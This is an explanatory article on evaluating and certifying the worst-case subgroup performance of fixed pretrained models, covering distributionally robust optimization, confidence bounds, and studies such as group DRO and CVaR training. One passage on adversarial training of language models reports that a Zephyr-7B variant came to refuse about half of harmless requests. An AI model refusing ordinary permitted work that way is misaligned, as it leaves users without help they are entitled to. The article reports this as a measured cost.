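# Evaluating and certifying the robustness of large pretrained models without retraining them

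## What does it mean to certify a model that is already trained?

Robustness certification puts a guaranteed limit on how badly a machine-learning model can perform when the data it is used on differ from the data it was tested on. It matters most for *pretrained models*, which are neural networks whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside them) come from earlier training, usually on very large datasets. A hospital that buys a diagnostic network, or a firm that rents a language model, takes those weights as given and can often do little to the model beyond measuring its performance.

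The evaluator starts with a model θ, which turns an input X into a prediction θ(X), and a *loss* ℓ(θ(X), Y), which measures how wrong the prediction is when the true answer is Y. The simplest choice, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. The evaluator also has a held-out sample of n labelled examples not used in training. These come from a distribution P, a rule for how often each kind of example occurs. After deployment, the examples come from a distribution Q, which nobody has yet observed and may differ from P.

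*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) studies this setting and requires the sample to be independent of the training data. If the weights were fixed before the sample was drawn, the n losses are independent measurements of the same quantity, and elementary statistics applies to them however many weights the network has. The argument fails if test examples leaked into the training data.

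A model can have high average accuracy on a held-out sample and still fail a whole group of people. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that it contains 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. A classifier that gets 2% of the images wrong in each of the three larger groups and gets every blond man wrong would have an overall error rate of 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%, or just under 3%. A claim that it is 97% accurate would be true.

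Real pretrained models show milder versions of the same thing. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) ran simulations with TabPFN, a network that makes predictions on a new table from labelled rows supplied with the query. Two majority groups made up 90% of the labelled rows and two minority groups the remaining 10%, while the test set held all four in equal numbers. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups and about 31% on the worst group.

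### Kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is used on. The two examples above are *subpopulation shift*, which Kim and colleagues define as a shift where training and deployment data are mixtures of the same groups, P = π₁P₁ + … + π_K P_K, and only the proportions π change. There are more blond men in the deployment data, but they look the same as before.

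Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers moves:

- *Covariate shift* changes how often each input occurs, p(x), and leaves the relation of answer to input, p(y|x), alone. A hospital that starts admitting older patients is a case, provided that disease depends on age and symptoms as it did before.
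- *Label shift* changes how often each answer occurs, p(y), and leaves p(x|y) alone. An epidemic makes a disease commoner without altering its symptoms.
- *Concept shift* changes p(y|x) itself. A language model trained before 2023 may answer that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, when the right answer has become Inter Miami.

Subpopulation shift can fall into more than one of these categories. If the group can be determined from the input, changing the group proportions changes only p(x), which is covariate shift. Otherwise, the same change can also alter p(y|x), because the mix of groups among people with the same input may change.

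An evaluator with a fixed held-out sample needs to know whether reweighting its examples can reproduce the shift. Reweighting can represent more blond men, older patients or a more common disease, as long as the sample contains some of each. It cannot represent Messi's transfer, because every example in the sample has the old answer.

### The uncertainty set and the worst case

Since nobody knows Q in advance, the evaluator names a collection 𝒬 of distributions that deployment might plausibly bring. This is the *uncertainty set*; part of the literature calls it the ambiguity set. The *worst-case risk* of the model is then

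$$R(\theta;\mathcal{Q}) \;=\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta(X),Y)\big],$$

the highest average loss that any distribution in the set produces. ("Sup", for supremum, is the maximum, or the value the losses approach if there is no maximum.)

The worst-case risk depends heavily on the choice of 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains every mixture of the four groups in the hair-colour example, the worst-case risk is 100%, because the average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group error rates and is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, blond men. If the evaluator assumes that blond men will never exceed 5% of the photographs, the worst case drops to 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2%, or 6.9%. If 𝒬 contains all distributions, the worst case is 100% for any model that makes even one mistake, since some distribution puts all its weight on that mistake. A bound like this is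 called *vacuous*, meaning that it is valid but useless.

Useful sets therefore restrict the shift. One option is a neighbourhood of P with an adjustable radius. When the radius is zero, the set contains only P and the worst case is the ordinary average. Li and colleagues instead use every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to list the groups beforehand.

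Much of the mathematics comes from *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning the decision is the choice of weights, and DRO solves

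$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta(X),Y)\big].$$

Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximization "nature's subproblem". Post-hoc evaluation keeps this problem and drops the outer minimization over the weights θ. During training, the worst-case distribution changes with the weights, so the inner problem must be solved repeatedly. An evaluator holds θ fixed and solves it once, using a method that need not provide gradients for improving the network. But evaluation doesn't fix the model. A hospital that finds a 40% error rate on its worst subgroup still has the same model, though it now knows where not to use it.

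### Scores, estimates, bounds and proofs

Four kinds of figure go by the name of robustness result, and they license very different claims.

A *benchmark score* is a model's average on one fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", the accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because the benchmark's makers might have picked other questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still an average over similar questions, so it doesn't measure how accurate a model is when the kind of question shifts.

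An *estimate of worst-case loss* does address shift, but it is a single number computed from a finite sample, so it can be too high or too low. If the held-out photographs include 50 blond men and the classifier gets all of them right, the estimated error rate for that group is zero. The true rate could still be 4%, since a classifier with that error rate would get all 50 right about 13% of the time.

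To compute an *upper confidence bound*, the evaluator chooses a tolerated probability of error δ, say 5%, and uses a procedure whose output lies above the true worst-case loss for at least 95% of the samples that could have been drawn. An unlucky sample can still make the bound wrong, but with probability at most δ.

A *deterministic proof* removes that risk too. It works from the network's weights, without sampling, and establishes, for instance, that no change to a photograph's pixels within some limit will alter the predicted class. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of such methods, why they scale poorly. The exact version of the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method rises steeply as networks grow, and looser versions that run faster often give bounds too weak to use. Scale is still a main concern, and the yearly contest of verification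 tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares them on scalability and speed. A proof about one photograph also doesn't show for what share of future photographs such a proof would succeed. To estimate that share, the evaluator has to go back to sampling.

The word *certificate* fits the last two. A certificate is a bound on the loss over a stated uncertainty set, with a stated probability of being wrong, which is zero for a deterministic proof. The definition in *SoK* is equally broad, since it includes methods that may wrongly certify an input with a small preset probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that empirical estimates without guarantees fall short of certification.

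The word "certificate" sometimes has a looser meaning. Li and colleagues use "certificate of robustness" for a threshold α\*, the smallest subpopulation share at which worst-case loss is still acceptable. The true α\* would guarantee acceptable loss on every larger subpopulation, but an evaluator can only estimate it from data, and the estimate becomes a certificate once it has a confidence bound. The same paper derives upper confidence bounds for the worst-case loss itself.

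### An exact bound from counting failures

The simplest certificate of the statistical kind needs nothing beyond a count. Suppose the evaluator runs the model on n independent examples and sees k failures. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out in 1934 how high the true failure rate could be. Their upper bound U is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were U. If the true rate were higher, a count that low would be even less likely. The evaluator therefore rules out every rate above U, and is wrong to do so in at most a fraction δ of samples. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses no approximation.

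With no failures at all the sum has one term, (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, and so U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 5%:

- No failures in 300 trials put the failure rate below about 1% (0.99%).
- No failures in 50 trials put it below about 5.8%.

Both records show an observed error rate of zero, but the shorter one gives an upper bound nearly six times as high. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, approximates the bound after n trials without failure as 3/n, the "rule of three", so an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to certify a failure rate below 0.1%. Evaluators can also compute a bound when some trials fail. For example, 12 failures in 1,600 trials, an observed rate of 0.75%, give an upper bound of 1.21%. Some authors, including Nazeri and colleagues, use the two-sided version, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit. This version gives upper limits of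 1.2% and 7.1% for the two failure-free records above, so it is worth checking which version a published figure uses.

The more familiar error bar, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable where a certificate matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that it has zero width when a model gets every question right. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They also find Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary, and recommend intervals whose coverage is close to 95% but not guaranteed to reach it. Scholz prefers the conservative bound for rare and harmful events and treats its extra width as a precaution. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is sensible for routine comparisons of models, but a certificate is a promise about the error probability, so the guarantee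 justifies a wider interval.

Certifying small subgroups takes a lot of data. If blond men make up 1% of the data, an evaluator needs about 5,000 photographs to find 50 of them and about 30,000 to find 300. Turning group bounds into a worst-case certificate requires no further correction. If the evaluator computes a 95% upper bound on the error rate of each of four groups, the largest is a valid 95% bound for the worst group, because the truly worst group is fixed before sampling and its own bound fails in at most 5% of samples. A correction is needed only to claim that all four bounds hold at once. Dividing δ by four is enough, and it raises the bound for a group with no errors in 50 photographs from 5.8% to 8.4%.

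All of this assumes independent trials from the distribution in question, so fifty photographs of the same man do not count as fifty trials. A bound computed from the pooled sample, without regard to groups, holds only for P, the single member of its uncertainty set.

### Why the model stays as it is

An evaluator who finds that a model performs badly in the worst case might want to retrain it with a robust objective. However, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that training a deep network from scratch, or even fine-tuning one, can take a lot of time and money, and that for a rare disease there may not be enough data to train on. Evaluation can still help in such cases by showing where the model is safe to use or which of several available models to pick.

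Limited access can also rule out retraining. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns answers but keeps the weights private, and a developer who publishes the weights may still withhold the training data. Measuring a model's robustness requires much less access. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that needs only black-box access and tests a network until it has enough results to prove a probabilistic property of it.

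Robust training may not improve robustness even when the money, weights and data are available. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models, and found that existing methods improve subgroup robustness under some types of shift but not others.

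## Why is it hard to train a very large network to be robust?

Robust training can fail for several reasons besides a shortage of computing power. The most basic is that a large network can fit its training data perfectly, and a perfect fit minimizes both the average and the worst-case loss.

### Fitting every training example

The best-known robust training method is *group DRO*. The developer lists the groups in advance and trains the network to minimize the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

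$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta(X_i),Y_i),$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all the examples.

These objectives conflict only while the network still makes mistakes on its training data. A network that *interpolates* the data fits every training example. Losses are never negative, so a group that makes up a share p of the data has an average loss of at most 1/p times the overall average. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs, so once the overall training loss has fallen to 0.0001, their average loss is at most about 0.012. If the overall loss reaches zero, so does the loss of every group, and the network minimizes both objectives. The group DRO objective then gives no reason to prefer one interpolating network to another,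 even if they perform very differently on new photographs of blond men.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on three datasets, each containing a shortcut that works for most training examples and fails for a small group:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
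- In CelebA, 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with an implication.

They used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for the photographs and BERT, a language model with about 110 million, for the sentences. They trained each network to convergence with standard settings, and both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Group DRO made no difference on the CelebA test set, where both methods had an average accuracy of about 95% and an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group.

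They then kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly. One way was a much stronger *ℓ2 penalty*, a term added to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The other was *early stopping*, which ends training after a few passes through the data. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
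|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When a network can't fit all its training data, ERM fits the small group poorly, because errors there add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7% under ERM, compared with 97.5% under group DRO, and most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 3 points.

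The top row doesn't fully fit the explanation. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly at convergence, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. The remedy also needs careful tuning. The penalty had to be 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, and a stronger penalty didn't help BERT at all. Even with the penalty, small groups generalized worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, with C a tuning constant, to give small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

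A smaller network would avoid interpolation, but it might lose a different kind of robustness. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) studies *class stability*, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It proves that when d is large, a classifier with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions has a class stability of at most √(p/(nd)), up to constants. If p is close to n, the bound is about 1/√d, which is small for images. Keeping the bound from shrinking as d grows takes on the order of n × d parameters. That is about 150 million for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images with 3,072 colour values each.

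The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy a concentration condition, as Gaussian data do. It concerns small changes to an input and doesn't bound the error under a shift between subgroups. Von Berg and colleagues cite theoretical results in both directions on whether a larger network helps under such a shift. So the theory doesn't support using a smaller network or show that a larger one will perform better on subgroups.

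### Computing the worst case

Group DRO takes little compute because the developer has already named the groups. Without named groups, the natural target is every subpopulation above a certain size, the uncertainty set Li and colleagues use for evaluation. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives a method for training against it.

Their method has to separate bad luck from bad performance. A single high loss may be due to noise in the answer, whereas a cluster of high losses among similar inputs points to a subpopulation that the model handles badly. What matters is the *conditional risk*, the expected loss among examples with the same attributes. But the data usually hold just one example for each combination of attributes, so nobody observes the conditional risk directly. Duchi and colleagues get around this by smoothing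 the losses over neighbouring examples. In the version that performed best in their simulations, the worst-case term is the minimum, over matrices B with no negative entries, of

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^{2}\right)^{1/2}+\;\frac{L}{\epsilon n^{2}}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert\,B_{ij}.$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the subscript + means that only the part above the threshold η counts. The entry B_ij is the amount of loss moved from example i to example j, which incurs a penalty proportional to the distance between them. The constants L and ε set the size of this penalty. An isolated high loss can be spread over its neighbours with little penalty, so it adds almost nothing to the total. If the neighbours also have high losses, the loss must be moved farther, and the total stays high.

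The matrix has an entry for every pair of training examples. With n = 10,000 examples, that makes 100 million variables, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each, which a modern processor can handle. The 162,770 photographs in CelebA would require 26.5 billion variables, about a thousand times the number of weights in ResNet-50, and 106 gigabytes to store them. Duchi and colleagues update the weights, the threshold and the matrix together by gradient descent, rather than solving a convex program with n² variables at every gradient step, as Li and colleagues describe the method. Each full step still has to deal with all n² entries. The problem is convex only if the loss is convex in the model's weights, which is true for linear models but not for neural networks. Duchi and colleagues' experiments used small linear models to predict word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

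Deep-learning developers normally avoid large computations by training on small random batches. The average loss of a batch is an unbiased estimate of the overall average, but small batches give poor estimates for rare groups or the highest losses. A batch of 32 CelebA photographs contains 0.27 blond men on average, and about three batches in four contain none. Ranking the examples by loss doesn't solve the problem, because the largest loss in a batch of 32 typically lies near the edge of the worst 3%, which is too low an estimate of the average of the worst 1%. Larger batches help, but they need more memory.

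Even with unlimited computing power, the method may need a great deal of data. Duchi and colleagues prove that the trained model's worst-case loss approaches a target value at a rate of n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of attributes that can define a subpopulation. Li and colleagues round this to n^(−1/d). At the rounded rate, halving the gap to the target with ten attributes takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many examples, compared with four times as many at the usual rate for an average, n^(−1/2).

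This slow rate is a worst-case guarantee that partly reflects the limits of what Duchi and colleagues could prove, and their method can do better in practice. In simulations with 50 attributes, their models had a lower worst-case loss than ordinarily trained models once there were more than 1,000 examples. They also proved that their formula gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4) whatever the number of attributes.

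### Missing labels and uncertainty sets that are too broad

Listing the groups avoids the n² program, but someone then has to record which group each training example belongs to. That can be expensive, and it may be illegal. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to ask loan applicants about their race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination law.

A developer without labels can instead use *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of individual examples with the highest losses. This needs neither groups nor a matrix of pairs, but it allows any collection of examples to count as a subpopulation, including one made up entirely of mistakes. Under the 0-1 loss, if a classifier's error rate e is at least α, the worst fraction α consists only of errors and the worst-case error rate is 100%. If e is smaller, the worst-case error rate is e/α. For a given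 α, the result therefore depends only on the average error rate, so a classifier that spreads its errors evenly gets the same score as one with the same error rate that makes all its errors on blond men.

Other losses keep more information, but noise can still distort training. One of Duchi and colleagues' simulations fits a line through the origin. About 85% of the examples lie to the right of zero and have noisy answers, while the other 15% lie to the left and have noise-free answers. The line with the lowest average loss fits the right side well but has a high loss on the left. Training on the worst individual losses doesn't fix this, because most of them come from noisy examples on the right that no line could predict. Sagawa and colleagues object more generally that broad uncertainty sets can produce overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible distributions.

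Group labels also matter when the developer decides which version of a model to keep. Training produces many versions, with different settings and stopping points. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among them without group labels, using six datasets. Picking the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available version. Picking the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only ordinary class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Missing group labels are therefore a smaller obstacle to choosing a version than they seem, at least where the neglected groups overlap with neglected classes.

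### Small average gains across many datasets

The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA might occur only on datasets with an obvious shortcut. *Change is Hard* is the broadest test of this. Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each of 20 methods on each of 12 datasets, then reran the best combination three times. Their main results come from the hardest case, where neither the training nor the validation data have group labels, so group DRO has to treat each class as a group.

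Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training and 64.5% for group DRO. Most of this gain comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Over the other 11 datasets its average gain was 2.0 points, and it did worse than ordinary training on five of them. CVaR training, which doesn't need groups, averaged 57.8%, lower than ordinary training.

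The type of shift explains much of the variation. Robust methods helped where the training data contained a misleading correlation or where one class was rare. They helped little where an attribute was rare but not correlated with the answer, and they did slightly worse than ordinary training where the test data contained groups missing from the training data. The last result is unsurprising, since reweighting can't add examples of a missing group.

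Deep feature reweighting (DFR) had the highest average, 66.2%. It keeps the features that the network learned in ordinary training and refits only the final classifying layer on balanced data. To see why this works, Yang and colleagues split networks into a feature extractor and a classifier and balanced the training of each part separately. Balancing the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under misleading correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, while balancing the feature extractor changed it by less than half a point in either case. Better features helped only for rare attributes, by 1.1 points. So for the shifts where robust training works best, nearly all of the benefit was available without retraining most of the network.

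They also found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining dataset grew from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about a million labelled photographs, to much larger datasets. A developer may therefore gain more robustness by choosing a better pretrained model than by training an existing one to be robust.

Across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy was associated with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of the model's positive answers was correct in the worst-affected class. For a diagnostic model, that means more false alarms for some condition.

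### Attempts to scale robust training

Since 2025 several groups have tried to make DRO practical for deep networks. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the optimizers. Developers usually train networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while most DRO methods take plain gradient steps. Some leading methods also store a table with one row per training example and one column per weight. For a ResNet-18 network with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that table would hold about 550 billion numbers.

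Their optimizer, ALSO, does not use the table. It updates the network with an Adam-like step and keeps a separate list of weights for the groups, or for individual examples if there are no groups. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups or examples with high losses, and a penalty prevents all the weight from going to a single one. Feoktistov and colleagues report that ALSO adds insignificant overhead compared with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

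ALSO had the best average score on 11 of 14 tabular datasets, but mostly by small margins. Its error was 1.8% below AdamW's on a weather dataset and less than 0.1% below on one from Microsoft. These scores are averages over the test set and don't show how the worst subgroup fared. In an experiment with ResNet-18, the researchers removed most of the examples of one class from CIFAR-10 and tested on balanced data. ALSO beat the other methods there, most clearly when one class was at least 30 times as common as the other.

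Du, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PERO*, fine-tuned a pretrained BERT-family model with millions of weights that classifies encrypted internet traffic, for instance to detect malware. At each step, standard CVaR training ran the full model on 64 candidate examples and trained it on the 32 with the highest losses. A step took 1.57 seconds and used 26.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.86 seconds and 11.6 gigabytes for ordinary training. PERO predicts the candidates' losses with a small network instead of computing them with the full model. This reduced each step to 0.83 seconds and 11.75 gigabytes, about the same as ordinary training.

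The small network's predictions are rough. Late in training, about 65% to 70% of its picks for the 16 hardest examples in a batch of 32 were right, compared with 50% for random picks. Even so, overall accuracy on a dataset of 12 kinds of network service rose from 97.68% with ordinary training to 98.60%. Du and colleagues also report that accuracy on the 10% of examples with the highest losses rose from 76.8% to 86.0%, but this adds no information. If all the errors fall within that tenth, its error rate is exactly ten times the overall rate, so 2.32% and 1.40% become 23.2% and 14.0%. Higher average accuracy doesn't show that errors are spread more evenly over subpopulations. Stronger evidence comes from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. It rose from 59.6% to 78.0% among the worst tenth of examples, so the improvement wasn't confined to the most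 common classes.

They also tested group DRO, which did worse than ordinary training on this dataset. But they had no group labels, so they adapted the method to weight individual examples. The result therefore isn't evidence against group DRO with real groups.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) study adversarial training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has disguised them. The largest models in this work have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Existing methods minimize the average loss over the attacks. Zhang and colleagues add WARDEN, which gives each attack a weight proportional to exp(ℓ_i/(λ+κ)), where ℓ_i is the attack's loss, κ is a constant and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. If two attacks have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 7.4 times the weight when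 λ + κ = 1, but only 1.2 times the weight when λ + κ = 10. This weighting solves the worst-case problem for distributions close to the training data, as limited by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. WARDEN needs only the losses that the existing method already computes, and Zhang and colleagues report that it takes a comparable amount of computation.

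The effect varied between models. Adding WARDEN to a method called CAPO cut the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, with almost no change in the model's usefulness. On Zephyr-7B the same combination cut it from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, and few users would accept a model that refuses half of all ordinary requests. The results also depended on how λ was set. Recomputing it at every step gave the 20.6% on Mistral-7B, while fixing it at 5 gave 53.6%, which is worse than CAPO alone.

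Zhang and colleagues used 40 harmful requests for these tests. If the requests were a random sample, even no successful attacks in 40 attempts would only put the true success rate below 7.2% with 95% confidence. WARDEN can reweight only the attacks in its training data, and it gives no guarantee against very different ones.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply DRO to another stage of language-model training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. They guard against a shift in preferences, as when a model's users want different things from the people who supplied the training data. Their method, DRO-REBEL, trains the model to match differences in reward between two answers under the worst distribution near the training data. Depending on how the developer measures distance between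 distributions, each update adds a penalty on gradients, a set of weights or the solution of a one-dimensional problem, and none of these needs a matrix of pairs. In their experiments, DRO-REBEL did better than earlier robust and non-robust methods on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training.

They also prove that the squared error in the model's parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is now the number of parameters. This is far faster than Duchi and colleagues' rate, but the proof assumes rewards that are linear in fixed features and a correspondingly simple form for the language model, so it doesn't cover training a full neural network.

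### Does the claim that robust training does not scale still hold?

Li and colleagues argue for evaluation partly because, they say, DRO methods "do not currently scale to modern large-scale NLP or vision applications", where models could have "hundreds of thousands of parameters". The claim that DRO does not scale to models of this size was already wrong in 2020, when Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to networks with 25 million and 110 million weights. The language models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are roughly 10,000 times larger than the models Li and colleagues describe, and reweighting added little overhead.

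The claim still holds in a narrower form, because none of these large-scale methods solves the problem that Duchi and colleagues posed, which is to protect every sufficiently large subpopulation defined by chosen attributes. The methods instead reweight listed groups, individual examples or distributions close to the training data. They therefore need little compute, but their results can't show that the model performs well on every large subpopulation. The experiments on language models also start from a pretrained model and change only its later training, so they don't show that robust pretraining is computationally practical.

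Li and colleagues also argue that robust training fails on networks that overfit, but this needs a similar qualification. Robust training worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA with known groups, strong regularization and careful tuning. It is less dependable elsewhere, and a developer can't tell from the training data whether it has worked. For example, the CelebA network with 41.1% accuracy on its worst group had classified all its training photographs correctly.

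Held-out data avoid that problem because the network hasn't fitted them, so its errors remain visible. But as in robust training, the evaluator has to estimate the conditional risk while observing only one loss for each example.

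## How is a fixed model's performance on its worst subgroup calculated?

The evaluator first chooses the *core attributes* Z, which are the variables that can define a subpopulation, and α, the smallest share of the data that a subpopulation can make up and still be worth checking. For a hospital model, Z might be age, sex and ward, and α might be 10%. The method of Li and colleagues then estimates the highest average loss among all subpopulations that Z can define and that make up at least α of the data.

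This is most useful when there are many attributes or when some are continuous. Ten yes-or-no attributes split the data into 1,024 groups. A held-out sample of 10,000 examples would then average fewer than ten per group, which is too few to measure each group's error rate.

### Subpopulations of share α or more

Let P_Z be the distribution of the core attributes in the data. Another distribution Q_Z is a subpopulation of share a if the data are a mixture of it and some remainder Q′_Z:

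$$P_Z = a\,Q_Z + (1-a)\,Q'_Z .$$

The uncertainty set 𝒬_α contains every Q_Z for which this holds with some a ≥ α.

The remainder can't be negative, so no value of Z can be more than 1/α times as common in Q_Z as in P_Z. Any reweighting of the data within this limit is also in the set. If 8% of a hospital's patients are over 85 and α = 0.2, the set includes every deployment in which up to 40% are over 85, as long as no other kind of patient becomes more than five times as common. A subpopulation in this sense needn't have a sharp boundary, since it can include only half of the patients of a certain age.

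The *worst-case subpopulation performance* W_α is the highest average of the conditional risk μ(Z) over this set:

$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta(X),Y)\mid Z\big],\qquad W_\alpha=\sup_{Q_Z\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_Z}\big[\mu(Z)\big].$$

Only the distribution of Z changes here. The conditional risk given Z stays the same as in the held-out data, so W_α doesn't cover a deployment where the model gets worse for patients of the same age, sex and ward.

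### From a search over distributions to a single number

As defined, W_α requires a search over an infinite set of distributions. A short argument reduces the search to one number. Let L(Z) be the weight that Q_Z gives to each value of Z relative to P_Z. The weights must lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1, and the evaluator wants the largest possible value of E[L(Z)μ(Z)]. Because the weights average 1, for any number η,

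$$\mathbb{E}[L\mu]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[L(\mu-\eta)]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}(\mu-\eta)_+ .$$

The inequality holds because no choice of weights gives a larger value than setting them to their maximum, 1/α, wherever μ exceeds η and to zero elsewhere. So every η gives an upper bound on W_α.

One choice of η makes the bound exact. Let q be the (1 − α)-quantile of μ(Z), the level that separates the worst share α of conditional risks from the rest. Weights of 1/α above q and zero below it average 1, so they are allowed, and with η = q both sides of the inequality are equal. (If many examples have a conditional risk of exactly q, they get a smaller weight that brings the average to 1.) Therefore

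$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\mu(Z)-\eta\big)_+ +\eta\right\}.$$

This is the standard formula for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), applied to μ(Z). W_α is therefore the average of the worst fraction α of conditional risks, whereas CVaR training averages the worst individual losses.

### A worked example with five groups

Suppose that Z identifies five groups of equal size and that a classifier has error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 30% on them. Its average error rate is 10.4%. The worst 40% of the data consists of the last two groups, so W_0.4 is 20%. The worst 30% consists of the last group and half of the one before it:

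$$W_{0.3}=\frac{0.2\times 30\%+0.1\times 10\%}{0.3}=23.3\% .$$

The dual formula gives the same answer. With η = 10%, only the worst group exceeds the threshold, by 20 points, so E(μ − η)₊ is 4% and the total is 4%/0.3 + 10% = 23.3%.

| Smallest share α | W_α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 15.3% |
| 0.4 | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.3% |
| 0.2 or less | 30.0% |

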